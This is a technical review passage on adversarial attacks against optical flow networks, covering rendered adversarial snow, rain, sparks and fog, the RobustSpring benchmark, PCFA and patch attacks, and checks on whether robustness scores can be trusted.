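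Meshkin's formula approximates the sorted result. McGuire and Bavoil (2013) explain in *Weighted Blended Order-Independent Transparency* that it comes close when opacities are low and colours similar, but that highly opaque layers can produce colours outside the range of the originals. For example, three white flakes with an opacity of 0.5 each, stacked on the background of 0.4, give 1.3, while sorting them would give 0.925. McGuire and Bavoil's own formula avoids such values by multiplying the shares of the background that each layer lets through, (1 − θ₁B₁)(1 − θ₂B₂) and so on, instead of subtracting the sum of all opacities from 1.

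### Settings for snow, rain, sparks and fog

The same renderer produces all four kinds of weather. The table combines the settings from the supplement by Schmalfuss and colleagues with the commands on the code page.

| | Snow | Rain | Sparks | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles per frame pair | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 60 |
| Largest template, in pixels | 71 | 51 | 41 | 451 |
| Colour | white | white | red, varied | white |
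| Vertical motion, in scene units | 0.2 down | 0.2 down | 0.05 up | none |
| Random change of direction | none | up to 4° | up to 60° | none |
| Streak length, as a share of the motion | no blur | 0.15 | 0.3 | no blur |
| Copies per particle (K) | none | 20 | 10 | none |
| Opacity scale | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

Rain differs from snow mainly in its streaks and smaller templates. The renderer draws each drop as 20 copies along its path, which comes to 60,000 templates per frame. A streak length of 0.15 means that the copies cover 15% of the drop's path between the frames, as if the shutter were open for 15% of that time. Rain and snow fall equally fast in these settings, whereas real rain falls several times faster than snow. Comparing the two therefore shows the effect of a particle's appearance more than its speed.

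Fog consists of a few huge, faint clouds. The largest template is taller than a Sintel frame, and the clouds shrink much more slowly with distance than snowflakes do. The clouds stay in place in the scene, so they move in the image only when the camera does. The supplement lists alpha blending for fog, but the command on the code page uses additive blending. Anyone reproducing the fog results should check which method the published images use.

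Schmalfuss and colleagues chose these four settings to be visibly different rather than as disruptive as possible, because several of the most disruptive combinations they tried looked like snow. For snow, they used 3,000 particles because 5,000, although more disruptive, took more computation.

### Real street scenes without exact depth

The renderer requires a depth at every pixel, but KITTI's laser scans leave gaps in the depth map, so Schmalfuss and colleagues filled them by interpolation. They estimated the camera's motion from the rigid parts of the scene. If a building appears to come 1 metre closer between two frames, the camera must have moved 1 metre towards it. A least-squares fit finds the rotation and shift that best align the three-dimensional points of these rigid parts in one frame with the same points in the next.

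Errors in the depth map affect which particles the renderer hides. For instance, interpolation may give the sky the depth of a nearby roof, so the renderer wrongly hides the snow beyond that distance. Added snow can also look implausible, because many KITTI scenes show bright sunshine, in which heavy snow is rare. Schmalfuss and colleagues tested random weather on KITTI but ran their attacks on Sintel, where the depth is complete.

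### The first version, for snow only

A year earlier, *Attacking Motion Estimation with Adversarial Snow* (Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, 2022) presented a simpler renderer. It already placed flakes in the scene, blurred them according to focus, projected them into both frames and hid any that were behind objects. It had no motion blur and produced only snow, which fell down and to the right. An attack could change the flakes' positions and opacity but not their colour.

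They tested it on Sintel with three networks and a zero-flow target. The table shows the target distances in pixels.

| | SpyNet | FlowNet2 | GMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 random flakes | 13.29 | 21.93 | 12.25 |
| 1,000 optimized flakes | 7.04 | 6.33 | 8.56 |
| 3,000 optimized flakes | 4.54 | 3.19 | 4.42 |
| 5,000 optimized flakes | 3.62 | 2.28 | 2.29 |

The optimized snow removed most of the predicted motion, although the flakes were falling and the camera was moving. Most of the effect came from optimizing the flakes' positions. Optimizing only the opacity of 3,000 flakes left GMA at 11.98 pixels, barely below its value for random snow. The particle count acts somewhat like a perturbation budget, because more flakes cover more of the image and give the optimizer more parameters to adjust. Robustness scores for different numbers of flakes are therefore not comparable.

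Snow optimized for one network had a weaker effect on the others. It left FlowNet2's predictions 14.21 to 16.54 pixels from zero flow and GMA's 10.33 to 10.67 pixels away, closer than random snow did. SpyNet's predictions were 13.44 and 13.80 pixels away, slightly farther than with random snow.

The 2022 paper also notes that the renderer could compute ground truth for the snowy frames because it has data on each flake's motion. By 2023, the same researchers considered this ground truth ambiguous for blurred, half-transparent particles and scored all networks against the clean prediction instead.

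### Longer videos and stereo cameras in RobustSpring

Schmalfuss and colleagues' renderer creates a separate set of particles for each frame pair. A frame in the middle of a video belongs to two pairs, so it gets two different versions, as it does with most of the faint perturbations.

For RobustSpring, Oei and colleagues extended the renderer so that snow and rain follow paths over many frames and appear in both views of a stereo camera. Each flake needs the correct disparity, the sideways shift between the left and right images. Disparity is larger for near objects than for far ones, so a flake with the wrong shift would appear at the wrong depth.

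Oei and colleagues also replaced additive blending with Meshkin's order-independent alpha blending and added global illumination, an idea from Halder and colleagues that adapts a particle's colour to the light from its surroundings. To process Spring's large frames, they sped up particle generation and ran more of the work in parallel. The resulting rain changes about 90% of the pixels in an image, while the snow changes about 60% because it has less motion blur. They didn't need gradients because they didn't optimize the particles against any network.

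Fog in RobustSpring does not consist of particles. It follows the Koschmieder model, which fades each pixel towards the brightness l of the sky as its depth D increases:

Î = I · e^(−D ln(20)/d_m) + l · (1 − e^(−D ln(20)/d_m)).

The visibility range d_m is the distance at which 5% of an object's own brightness remains. Oei and colleagues set d_m to 45 and l to 0.8. An object of brightness 0.4 then has an apparent brightness of 0.59 at a distance of 10 and 0.78 at a distance of 45, where it almost merges with the sky. This fog mainly removes contrast from distant surfaces and has no cloud edges that a network could track. It therefore tests something different from Schmalfuss and colleagues' fog, which produces 60 drifting shapes when the camera moves.

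Spring's test set posed another problem, because its makers withhold the depth and camera data along with the ground truth. Oei and colleagues estimated both from the images, which also avoided leaking information about the correct flow. For depth, they ran the network MS-RAFT+ on the stereo pairs to obtain the disparity d, and then calculated

Z = f_x · B / d,

where f_x is the focal length and B, in this formula, is the distance between the two cameras. On Spring scenes with known depth, the disparity was off by 1.09 pixels on average. An error of this size hardly matters for near objects but can matter for distant ones. If the disparity is 99 pixels instead of 100, the depth comes out 1% too large, but with 4 pixels instead of 5, it is 25% too large. Particles far from the camera are therefore the most likely to appear on the wrong side of an object.

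Oei and colleagues estimated the camera poses with COLMAP, a program that reconstructs camera positions from overlapping images. They could not measure its accuracy on Spring, because the estimated and true paths use different coordinate systems and aligning them would introduce further errors. Instead, they inspected the results visually and found that the snow and rain moved realistically.

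## Turning rendered weather into an attack

The renderer provides a gradient from the finished frames back to each particle. Schmalfuss and colleagues use this gradient to turn random weather into an attack. They run the network on the two frames, adjust the particles slightly so that the predicted flow gets closer to zero, and repeat. The scene, the number of particles, their shapes and their basic motion stay the same.

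### What the optimizer can change

Each particle has four adjustable properties: an offset δp₁ that moves it in both frames, an offset δp₂ that moves it only in the second frame, its colour γ and its opacity θ.

Each offset has three coordinates. With 3,000 particles, the optimizer adjusts 24,000 values if colour counts as one value per particle, or 30,000 if it counts as three (the paper describes it both ways). A faint perturbation of a Sintel frame pair has about 2.7 million values.

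Only δp₂ changes how a particle moves through the scene. A flake that falls 0.2 units still falls 0.2 units after δp₁ shifts its starting point. If δp₂ pushes it 0.01 units sideways, its path tilts by about 3 degrees.

The change of variables from PCFA keeps colour and opacity between 0 and 1, but it also makes values close to either limit hard for the optimiser to move. White snow starts at the upper limit, so its colour can barely change.

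### The loss and its penalty on offsets

The attack minimizes

L = AEE(f̌, fᵗ) + (α₁/N) Σⱼ ‖δp₁ʲ‖² / d₁ʲ + (α₂/N) Σⱼ ‖δp₂ʲ‖² / d₂ʲ,

where N is the number of particles, and d₁ʲ and d₂ʲ are the depths of particle j in the two frames. The first term pulls the prediction towards the target flow, and the other two discourage large offsets. Schmalfuss and colleagues set both weights, α₁ and α₂, to 1,000 and use a zero-flow target.

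The penalty depends on depth because the same shift in space looks smaller from farther away. With the invented camera from the rendering example, a sideways offset of 0.1 units moves a flake by 20 pixels at a depth of 4, but only 4 pixels at a depth of 20. If every flake moved this far in the first frame, the penalty would be 2.5 for flakes at depth 4 and 0.5 for flakes at depth 20.

Schmalfuss and colleagues divide by depth to encourage offsets of similar size in the image, but the formula only partly achieves this. Moving the near flakes by 4 pixels takes an offset of 0.02 units and adds a penalty of 0.1, a fifth of the penalty for moving the far flakes by the same number of pixels. Dividing by the squared depth would make the two penalties equal.

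### How far the particles can move

The attack uses Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable, for 750 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001. Each step renders the particles again and passes the gradient back through the network and the renderer. Schmalfuss and colleagues report that optimizing snow for Sintel's test set can take several days on an Nvidia A100 processor.

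The learning rate limits how far the attack can shift each flake, though the paper does not discuss this. Adam divides each gradient by its own recent magnitude, so a variable rarely moves by more than about the learning rate in one step. After 750 steps, an offset coordinate has therefore changed by at most about 0.0075 units. With the example camera, this is 1.5 pixels at a depth of 4, compared with the 40 pixels that a flake at that depth falls if the camera stands still.

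At offsets this small, the penalty has almost no effect. Even if every flake at depth 4 moved by 0.0075 units along all three axes, each penalty term would add only about 0.04 to the loss, while the attack changes the flow by several pixels. The number of steps and the learning rate appear to limit the particles' movement more than the penalty does.

The same calculation applies to colour and opacity. At this learning rate, a mid-grey particle's colour can change by about one level on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacks with snow, rain and sparks optimize all four properties, but they probably change little except the positions.

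### Constraints without a norm bound

Bounded attacks keep the perturbation too faint to notice. Snow is meant to be visible, so such a bound would rule it out before any optimization. For example, if snow changes a tenth of all colour values by 0.3, the root-mean-square change is about 0.095, or 19 times the budget of ε₂ = 0.005 used to rank networks under PCFA.

A norm also doesn't measure whether adversarial weather still looks and moves like weather, which is what matters here. Moving a small white flake 3 pixels across a dark wall changes some colour values drastically, but the picture still shows an ordinary flake.

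The renderer's three-dimensional model of the scene enforces most of this. The valid range for colour and opacity, the offset penalty and the short optimization restrict the attack further. Schmalfuss and colleagues report that optimization hardly moves the particles, and that a human observer could not tell the original and optimized versions apart. They base this on example images and report no user study, but the claim is plausible because the offsets are only a pixel or two.

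Without a norm bound, different attacks share no common limit on how much they can change the image, so their scores are hard to compare. A snow score of 10 pixels and a PCFA score of 10 pixels come from image changes of very different sizes. Comparisons between networks are more meaningful when the attack on each network starts from the same particles and uses the same settings.

### Positions or colours

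To find out which properties matter, Schmalfuss and colleagues used artificial weather made of 3,000 particles that fall without motion blur. The particles start mid-grey, so they can become either lighter or darker. The team attacked the first five frame pairs of each of Sintel's 23 training scenes, 115 pairs in total. The six networks included FlowNetCRobust, the deepened FlowNetC that Schrodi and colleagues designed to resist patches. The table shows the robustness scores in pixels.

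| Optimized property | FlowNet2 | FlowNetCRobust | SpyNet | RAFT | GMA | FlowFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random particles) | 10.23 | 10.68 | 4.42 | 3.80 | 3.77 | 2.56 |
| Offset δp₁ | 13.54 | 15.65 | 7.08 | 7.39 | 8.64 | 5.33 |
| Offset δp₂ | 11.99 | 14.21 | 5.64 | 5.83 | 6.69 | 4.04 |
| Colour | 12.86 | 15.95 | 7.52 | 6.00 | 7.58 | 4.74 |
| Opacity | 11.70 | 14.45 | 6.75 | 5.29 | 6.24 | 3.56 |
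| Both offsets | 14.08 | 15.87 | 7.71 | 8.27 | 9.42 | 5.49 |
| Colour and opacity | 14.06 | 16.71 | 8.94 | 7.39 | 8.99 | 5.84 |
| Everything | 14.23 | 16.01 | 7.78 | 8.32 | 9.50 | 5.71 |

Optimizing everything more than doubled RAFT's score, from 3.80 to 8.32 pixels. FlowNet2's score rose by a smaller proportion, from 10.23 to 14.23, because the random particles had already changed its flow so much.

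Among the single properties, δp₁ had the largest effect on four of the six networks. Schmalfuss and colleagues find it natural that offsets to the motion affect motion estimation most, and add that δp₁ has an advantage because it acts on both frames. But δp₁ shifts each particle without changing its motion through the scene, so the attack seems to depend more on exactly where the particles are than on how they move. A shift of a pixel or less changes the brightness along a particle's edges and which part of the background it covers, so it may work partly like a faint perturbation confined to the particles.

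RAFT and GMA responded more to the offsets than to colour and opacity. The reverse was true for FlowNetCRobust, SpyNet and FlowFormer, while FlowNet2 responded about equally to both. Schmalfuss and colleagues suggest that this difference could matter for night scenes, where colour is scarce and a network should depend on it less.

Unequal learning rates weaken this comparison, however. According to the supplement by Schmalfuss and colleagues, the runs limited to colour, opacity or both used a learning rate of 0.001, a hundred times the rate in the other runs. At that rate, a grey value of 0.5 can move to about 0.18 or 0.82 in 750 steps. The particles could therefore change colour substantially, while the offsets in the other runs remained tiny. A higher learning rate for the offsets, or a lower one for colour, might have reversed the result for some networks.

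The different learning rates also explain why optimizing every property gave a lower score on SpyNet (7.78) than optimizing colour and opacity alone (8.94), even though it should be at least as effective. The run with every property used the lower rate, which left colour and opacity almost fixed, so its scores are within 0.22 pixels of those for the offsets alone on every network. An attack with a separate learning rate for each property would probably be stronger than any in the table.

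### Random weather as a baseline

An adversarial score combines the effect of having particles in the scene with the effect of optimizing them. Schmalfuss and colleagues measured the effect of having particles on the full Sintel training set, using many kinds of random weather. The table shows some of their robustness scores, in pixels.

| Random particles | FlowNet2 | FlowNetCRobust | SpyNet | RAFT | GMA | FlowFormer |
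|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 snowflakes | 3.94 | 5.28 | 3.55 | 1.39 | 1.16 | 0.83 |
| 3,000 snowflakes | 11.95 | 10.29 | 6.75 | 5.03 | 4.14 | 3.27 |
| 5,000 snowflakes | 23.42 | 14.62 | 8.67 | 9.81 | 7.91 | 5.53 |
| Rain | 10.86 | 11.52 | 4.64 | 3.50 | 2.49 | 2.05 |
| Sparks | 12.57 | 12.07 | 4.21 | 3.74 | 2.95 | 3.03 |
| 3,000 small particles, not falling | 5.48 | 5.52 | 4.41 | 4.58 | 4.41 | 4.47 |

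The number of particles matters most. With five times as many snowflakes, RAFT's score rises sevenfold and FlowNet2's nearly sixfold, while SpyNet's slightly more than doubles. Schmalfuss and colleagues conclude that many small, bright particles are the most disruptive, and note that the usual training datasets contain nothing similar.

Motion blur has a less uniform effect. RAFT's score falls steadily as the streaks get longer, from 5.03 pixels without blur to 3.50 for the rain setting. FlowNet2's score rises from 11.95 to 15.60 with the shortest streaks, then falls to 10.86. The templates also shrink as the streaks lengthen, so blur may not be the only cause.

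The particles in the last row of the table stay in place in the scene and move in the image only when the camera does. All six networks score between 4.41 and 5.52 pixels with these particles, whereas under falling snow their scores range from 3.27 to 11.95. FlowNet2 and FlowNetCRobust apparently have more trouble with the particles' own motion than with their presence. The two settings also differ in particle templates, opacity and blending, so a cleaner test would compare falling snow with the same snow held still.

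### What optimization adds to snow

Schmalfuss and colleagues report random and adversarial scores on the same frames only for snow. The frames are the full Sintel training set, and both versions of the snow use 3,000 flakes. The last column is the random score divided by the adversarial one.

| | Random snow | Adversarial snow | Increase | Random as a share of adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
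| FlowNet2 | 11.95 | 16.83 | 4.88 | 71% |
| FlowNetCRobust | 10.29 | 16.28 | 5.99 | 63% |
| SpyNet | 6.75 | 9.94 | 3.19 | 68% |
| RAFT | 5.03 | 10.32 | 5.29 | 49% |
| GMA | 4.14 | 9.85 | 5.71 | 42% |
| FlowFormer | 3.27 | 7.10 | 3.83 | 46% |

The increases range from about 3 to 6 pixels, a much narrower spread than that of the adversarial scores, so much of the ranking comes from the random snow. The networks rank in nearly the same order in both columns of scores, with only RAFT and SpyNet swapping places. FlowNet2 would be third best instead of last if the networks were ranked by the increase, and GMA would be second worst instead of second best.

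Adding more random snowflakes can do as much damage as optimizing a smaller number. RAFT's score is 9.81 pixels with 5,000 random flakes, almost the same as with 3,000 optimized ones. FlowNet2's score with 5,000 random flakes is 23.42 pixels, considerably worse than with 3,000 optimized ones. The adversarial score for 3,000 flakes is therefore a poor guide to how a network performs in heavier snowfall.

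The increase in score can also understate how far optimization moves the prediction, because both scores measure distance from the clean prediction. If random snow lengthens a vector from (10, 0) to (18, 0) and optimization then shortens it to (1, 0), the robustness score rises only from 8 to 9 pixels, even though optimization moved the prediction by 17. By the triangle inequality, the prediction moves at least as far as the score increases.

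Something similar probably happened to FlowNet2. The target distances from the 2022 experiments by Schmalfuss and colleagues imply that optimizing the snow moved FlowNet2's prediction by at least 18.74 pixels, SpyNet's by at least 8.75 and GMA's by at least 7.83. The snow and the attack differed somewhat from the 2023 versions, so these figures do not apply directly to the 2023 experiments, but they suggest that FlowNet2 is more sensitive to the optimization than its increase of 4.88 pixels implies.

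Neither paper reports the average distance between the random-snow and adversarial-snow predictions, which would directly measure the effect of optimization. The 2023 paper also omits target distances, so its tables do not show how close the predictions came to zero.

### Fog scores that fall under attack

Optimization raised the robustness scores for snow, but adversarial fog has lower scores than random fog on all six networks. The table gives the scores in pixels and includes a fainter version of random fog.

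| | FlowNet2 | FlowNetCRobust | SpyNet | RAFT | GMA | FlowFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fog, full training set | 4.72 | 5.25 | 5.87 | 3.59 | 3.66 | 3.24 |
| Adversarial fog, 115 pairs | 2.32 | 3.37 | 2.28 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Fainter random fog, full training set | 2.23 | 2.91 | 3.51 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 0.92 |

An attack that starts from random fog should normally end with a higher score than it started with. The gap also appears in the three retrained versions of RAFT that Schmalfuss and colleagues tested. These versions scored 3.52 to 3.57 pixels under random fog but 0.87 to 1.04 under adversarial fog. The paper, its supplement and the code page do not explain the difference.

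One possible cause is that the two experiments used different frames. For snow, though, the difference was in the opposite direction. All six networks had higher adversarial scores on the 115 pairs than on the full training set, and FlowNet2's was 21.37 pixels compared with 16.83. Fog's effect may depend more on the scene than snow's does. On KITTI, random fog changed SpyNet's flow by 11.48 pixels, nearly twice as much as on Sintel. Schmalfuss and colleagues attribute fog's stronger effect on KITTI partly to its deeper scenes and fewer foreground objects. The first five pairs of each Sintel scene may happen to be ones where fog has little effect.

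The rendering may also have differed. In the code by Schmalfuss and colleagues, the fog attack uses the softer, differentiable depth test, and softer edges give a network less to track. The uncertainty about fog's blending method is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because switching between the two methods changed the scores for sparks by at most 37%, whereas RAFT's fog score fell by 74%.

Adversarial fog also scores much like the fainter random fog, which has an opacity scale of 0.1 instead of 0.25, so the attack program may have rendered the clouds too faintly. The optimizer itself could hardly have made the scores so similar. It adjusts only 60 clouds, keeps them in place by leaving δp₂ at zero, and can change their opacity by less than 0.004 at the given learning rate. Moving a huge, blurred cloud by a pixel or two changes the image very little.

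The adversarial fog was therefore probably almost identical to the attack's starting fog. If so, unoptimized fog would score roughly 0.92 on the same 115 pairs with the same rendering. This can be checked, because the replication data from Schmalfuss and colleagues includes the random fog images, and their evaluation program can limit the number of pairs per scene. If those images also give a low score on the 115 pairs, that would suggest the choice of frames explains the 0.92, while a high score would suggest the rendering does.

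The adversarial fog scores are not yet evidence that networks withstand fog well. By the triangle inequality, RAFT's score of 0.92 means that its mean distance from zero flow changed by at most 0.92 pixels, so the attack made almost no progress towards its target. Random fog on the full training set had a larger effect without optimization.

### When the network reports the snow's own motion

A robustness score counts every change in the flow, including correct ones. Suppose snowflakes cover 10% of the image and move 30 pixels relative to the background. A network that reports the motion of every flake correctly and leaves the rest of the flow unchanged gets a robustness score of 3 pixels, while a network that ignores the snow scores 0. FlowFormer's score under random snow is 3.27.

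Oei and colleagues accept this consequence in RobustSpring because their score is meant to measure stability rather than accuracy. Snow is a nuisance for a car but may be part of the content for a video editor, so they publish separate results for each disturbance and users can leave out those that do not suit their purpose.

This is reasonable for choosing a network, but it leaves open how much of a weather score comes from correct particle motion. Oei and colleagues tested this by recomputing the scores without the pixels that the weather had altered. The rain scores changed by at most 5% and the snow scores fell by at most 25%, although about 90% of the pixels were removed for rain and 60% for snow. If the scores had come only from correct particle motion, they would have dropped to nearly zero.

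Oei and colleagues conclude that background errors account for at least 75% of the snow score. That is too strong if they averaged the score over only the snow-free pixels, as its definition suggests. Suppose the flow changes by an average of 10 pixels over the whole image and 7.5 pixels over the 40% without snow. The flow at the snow-covered pixels must then have changed by about 11.7 pixels on average, so the background accounts for only 30% of the total. The test does show that the disturbance spreads far into the background, where no definition of flow would justify it, but it cannot show which changes on the snow-covered pixels were correct.

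Another benchmark, *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (2024), avoids the question by rendering new snow particles in each frame and keeping only their general direction the same. A network's score therefore does not depend on whether it follows the flakes correctly, but the snow's motion is less realistic.

Comparing random with adversarial snow largely avoids the problem while keeping the motion realistic. The optimizer barely changes how the flakes move, so the correct flow is almost the same in both cases, whether or not it includes the snow. A network that followed every flake correctly would score nearly the same before and after optimization. RAFT's 5.03 pixels under random snow may include some correct particle motion, but the increase to 10.32 must be almost entirely error.

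## Checking that a robustness score can be trusted

A faulty attack still produces a robustness score, which can make the network look more fragile or more robust than it is. An evaluator can rarely tell which has happened from the score alone, but most faults leave traces that the evaluator can check.

### Inputs scaled differently from training

Colour values in a test should be scaled as they were in training. FlowNetC and FlowNet2 were trained on values between 0 and 1, minus the average of each colour channel. Schrodi and colleagues found that Ranjan and colleagues' tests used a range from −1 to 1 instead. This puts black and white 2 units apart instead of 1, which doubles the contrast of the frames and any patch in them.

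The table shows how much this mattered. The errors are in pixels on KITTI 2015, with the patch at the most damaging position.

| | Clean error | 102-pixel patch | 153-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC, −1 to 1 | 14.52 | 94.51 | 197.00 |
| FlowNetC, as in training | 11.50 | 52.66 | 51.99 |
| FlowNet2, −1 to 1 | 11.82 | 27.59 | 43.14 |
| FlowNet2, as in training | 10.07 | 12.40 | 13.36 |

With the wrong scaling, the larger patch did twice as much damage to FlowNetC as the smaller one, but the two did equal damage when the scaling was right.

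The fault shows up in the clean error, but only slightly. FlowNetC's clean error was 26% too high, while its error under the larger patch was nearly four times too high. Before attacking a network, an evaluator should therefore reproduce its published clean error and investigate even a small mismatch.

The range from −1 to 1 is correct for other networks. *A synthetic tubular image dataset with material correspondences and mechanical annotations* (2026) uses it for RAFT because RAFT's released preprocessing does. Each network in a comparison therefore needs its own preprocessing, and the attack should add its perturbation before preprocessing. If it adds the perturbation after scaling to −1 to 1, a bound of 0.02 covers 1% of the colour range instead of 2%.

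### Attacks that did not converge

When Schmalfuss and colleagues attacked RAFT, the cosine loss produced two misleading scores. With the negative-flow target and clipping, the score was 81.35 pixels, the highest of all, although the attack left the prediction 129.44 pixels from the target, twice as far as before. With the zero-flow target, the score was 0, which looks like perfect robustness.

Even if 81.35 pixels is a lower bound on RAFT's worst case, it is unsuitable for ranking networks, because how far a failed optimization pushes the flow is partly luck. If an attack fails this way on RAFT but converges on GMA, the difference in scores is weak evidence of which network is more robust. It is fairer to run several losses and targets on every network and keep each network's highest score.

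Recording the target distance at the start and end of the attack shows both failures. Recording it at every step also shows whether the attack was still improving when it stopped. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of PGD on image classifiers, logs the loss at each step along with the cosine similarity between successive gradients. A similarity near 1 means the attack is keeping a steady direction, a value near 0 means the direction is changing erratically, and a negative value means the attack is oscillating.

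The evaluator should also measure the norm of the finished perturbation. This is especially important for PCFA, which penalizes perturbations that exceed the budget but doesn't rule them out. If the norm is over the budget, the evaluator can scale the perturbation down and run the network again.

### Too few steps and only one frame

An attack that stops early gives too low a score, by an amount that can differ between networks. Agnihotri and colleagues observed this with two networks for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. After three steps of SegPGD, PSPNet seemed more robust than DeepLabV3, but from five steps onwards the order was reversed. CosPGD produced the reversed order after only three steps.

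No fixed number of PGD steps is enough for every network. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that evaluations of classifiers often use 1,000 or more, far above the 10 to 40 common in optical flow. A more elaborate optimizer doesn't remove the problem, since the same paper found that Auto-PGD, which adapts its step size, often performed no better than PGD with a fixed one. The practical check is to keep doubling the number of steps until neither the scores nor the ranking of networks changes much.

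*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* attacks RAFT with ten PGD steps, each a quarter of the perturbation bound. A colour value can reach the bound in four steps but needs eight to cross from one end of the allowed range to the other, so the attack has few steps in which to rearrange a perturbation.

This attack also alters only the first frame. An attack on both frames could always leave the second unchanged, so under the same L∞ bound its worst case is at least as bad. The one-frame attack also has a lower L2 limit. With a bound of 10/256, or about 0.039, the root-mean-square change over both frames is at most 0.028, compared with 0.039 when both frames can change. The test can still compare RAFT with and without the defence, but its scores are not comparable with those from attacks on both frames.

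### Gradients that mislead the attack

Some networks or defences, such as those that round the colours or add random noise, have gradients that don't lead an optimizer towards damaging changes. A gradient-based attack then fails even if the network is fragile. Researchers call this problem obfuscated gradients, and one way to test for it is to run an attack that needs no gradients.

Schrodi and colleagues used their striped black-and-white disc to test whether their deepened FlowNetC resisted optimized patches only because of misleading gradients. At the worst position, a disc 102 pixels wide raised the network's error from 9.95 to only 13.08 pixels, so misleading gradients were not the only reason for its resistance.

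For some of the other networks, the results with the disc cast doubt on the optimized patches. The table gives errors in pixels for discs and patches of the same width, both at the worst position.

| | Clean error | Optimized patch | Hand-drawn disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 11.50 | 52.66 | 46.12 |
| FlowNetS | 14.33 | 17.35 | 20.10 |
| FlowNet2 | 10.07 | 12.40 | 21.63 |
| SpyNet | 24.26 | 27.47 | 27.46 |
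| PWC-Net | 12.55 | 18.08 | 16.87 |
| RAFT | 5.86 | 8.48 | 8.69 |

The disc did more damage than the optimized patch to FlowNetS, FlowNet2 and RAFT. The optimizer could have produced the same stripes, so it failed to find a patch that is more harmful at its worst position. Obfuscated gradients may be the cause, or the optimizer may have favoured a different pattern because it trained each patch to work at random positions. In either case, the 12.40 pixels measured after correcting FlowNet2's preprocessing understate the network's vulnerability to patches.

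Defences should also be tested with an adaptive attack, which computes its gradients through both the network and the defence. An attack prepared on the undefended network may fail only because the defence has changed the function being attacked. The stochastic-resonance defence, for example, averages the features of slightly shifted copies of the image. On a classifier for the CIFAR-10 image dataset, making the attack adaptive lowered the defended accuracy under 100 PGD steps from 55.17% to 52.39%, still above the 46.37% without the defence. For optical flow, the defence is reported to recover up to 29.2% of the lost accuracy, but no adaptive result is given, so the true benefit may be smaller.

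They also regard the memory use of an adaptive attack as an advantage of the defence, since it rises from 346 MB to 10.6 GB for one small image. This may deter a real attacker, but in a worst-case test it only means the evaluator needs a larger graphics card.

In *Detection Defenses*, Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2024) re-examined ILP and LGS, two methods that detect patches and remove them from the image, and called both methods "an empty promise" in the paper's subtitle. Nobody had previously investigated how these methods affect the flow estimate itself. An evaluator should therefore report the error on clean images with the defence switched on, as well as the error under attack.

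### Equal numbers under different norms

A budget of 0.005 means something different under the L∞ and L2 norms. Let n = 2IC be the number of colour values in a frame pair. If no value changes by more than e, then

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²) ≤ √(n·e²) = e√(2IC).

The right-hand side is PCFA's limit for ε₂ = e. Every perturbation that satisfies ε∞ = e therefore also satisfies ε₂ = e.

A perturbation within the L2 bound can exceed the L∞ bound, because the L2 bound lets an attack concentrate the change on a few colour values. When the two bounds have the same numerical value, the best L2 attack is at least as strong as the best L∞ attack, and usually stronger.

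In their work on adversarial weather, Schmalfuss and colleagues compared PCFA at ε₂ = 0.005 with I-FGSM at ε∞ = 0.005 on the Sintel training set. RAFT's robustness score was 12.96 pixels under PCFA and 11.07 under I-FGSM. They describe PCFA as the stronger attack, but its bound also allowed more perturbations, and I-FGSM probably didn't use its full budget.

No conversion factor makes the two norms equivalent. To guarantee that an L2 attack on a typical KITTI image pair changes no value by more than 0.005, the evaluator would have to divide ε₂ by √2,794,500, or about 1,672. That would leave a budget of 0.000003, which is far too small for a useful test.

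The cleanest solution is to run both attacks under the same norm. Otherwise, the evaluator can measure the root-mean-square change of each final perturbation and plot the scores against that change, as Schmalfuss and colleagues did when they compared the two attacks at several budgets. This comparison still favours the L2 attack somewhat.

### PCFA against the patch attack

Comparing a faint perturbation with a patch is harder still, because the patch changes a few pixels drastically and leaves the rest alone. Schmalfuss and colleagues converted the patch into an approximate L2 budget. A disc 102 pixels in diameter covers about 8,171 pixels, or 1.75% of a KITTI frame of 1242 × 375. If it changes every colour value inside it by b, the root-mean-square change over the whole frame is

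ε₂ = √(8,171 / 465,750) · b ≈ 0.132b.

They assumed b lies between 3% and 30% of the colour range, which gives 0.40% to 3.97%. PCFA's budget was 0.50%, near the lower end of that range.

They call the estimate conservative because a uniform change has the smallest L2 norm of any change with the same mean size. The lower end is hard to believe for a colourful patch. Random colours on a mid-grey background would differ from the background by 25% on average and 29% in root mean square, which corresponds to ε₂ ≈ 3.8%. The patch probably had several times PCFA's budget.

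PCFA nevertheless changed the flow more on all five networks. Both attacks were universal, and the table shows their robustness scores in pixels.

| | FlowNet2 | SpyNet | PWC-Net | RAFT | GMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch attack | 0.99 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| PCFA | 3.29 | 2.25 | 2.99 | 3.52 | 3.81 |

Some of the patch's effect may come from correct predictions. The correct flow under a static patch is zero, while RAFT's clean flow on KITTI averages 32.37 pixels. If RAFT correctly predicted zero flow over 1.75% of an average frame, that alone would add about 0.57 pixels to its score, most of the 0.76 in the table.

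The paper is inconsistent about which dataset the comparison uses. The caption names KITTI, but the supplement describes training and testing on Sintel. The PCFA scores match the KITTI results for universal perturbations, while the source of the patch scores is uncertain. PCFA scores higher either way, since its Sintel scores, such as 8.44 pixels for RAFT, also exceed the patch scores for every network.

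Schmalfuss and colleagues conclude that PCFA benefits from having fewer constraints. That is plausible, but the attacks also differ in their loss and target. Testing the effect of the constraints alone would require using the same loss and target for both attacks.

### Frame size, weights and the choice of frames

Flow is measured in pixels, so shrinking the frames also shrinks the motion. Schrodi and colleagues reduced the KITTI frames to 640 × 256 for their perturbation attacks to save computation. For a 1242 × 375 frame, this scales horizontal motion to 52% and vertical motion to 68%, so a displacement of (40, 10) becomes about (20.6, 6.8). Unless the evaluator converts the vectors back to the original scale, the robustness score shrinks too, as does the highest score a zero-flow attack can reach. The attack also has only about a third as many colour values to alter. It is safer to keep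 the original size and pad the edges if a network requires particular dimensions.

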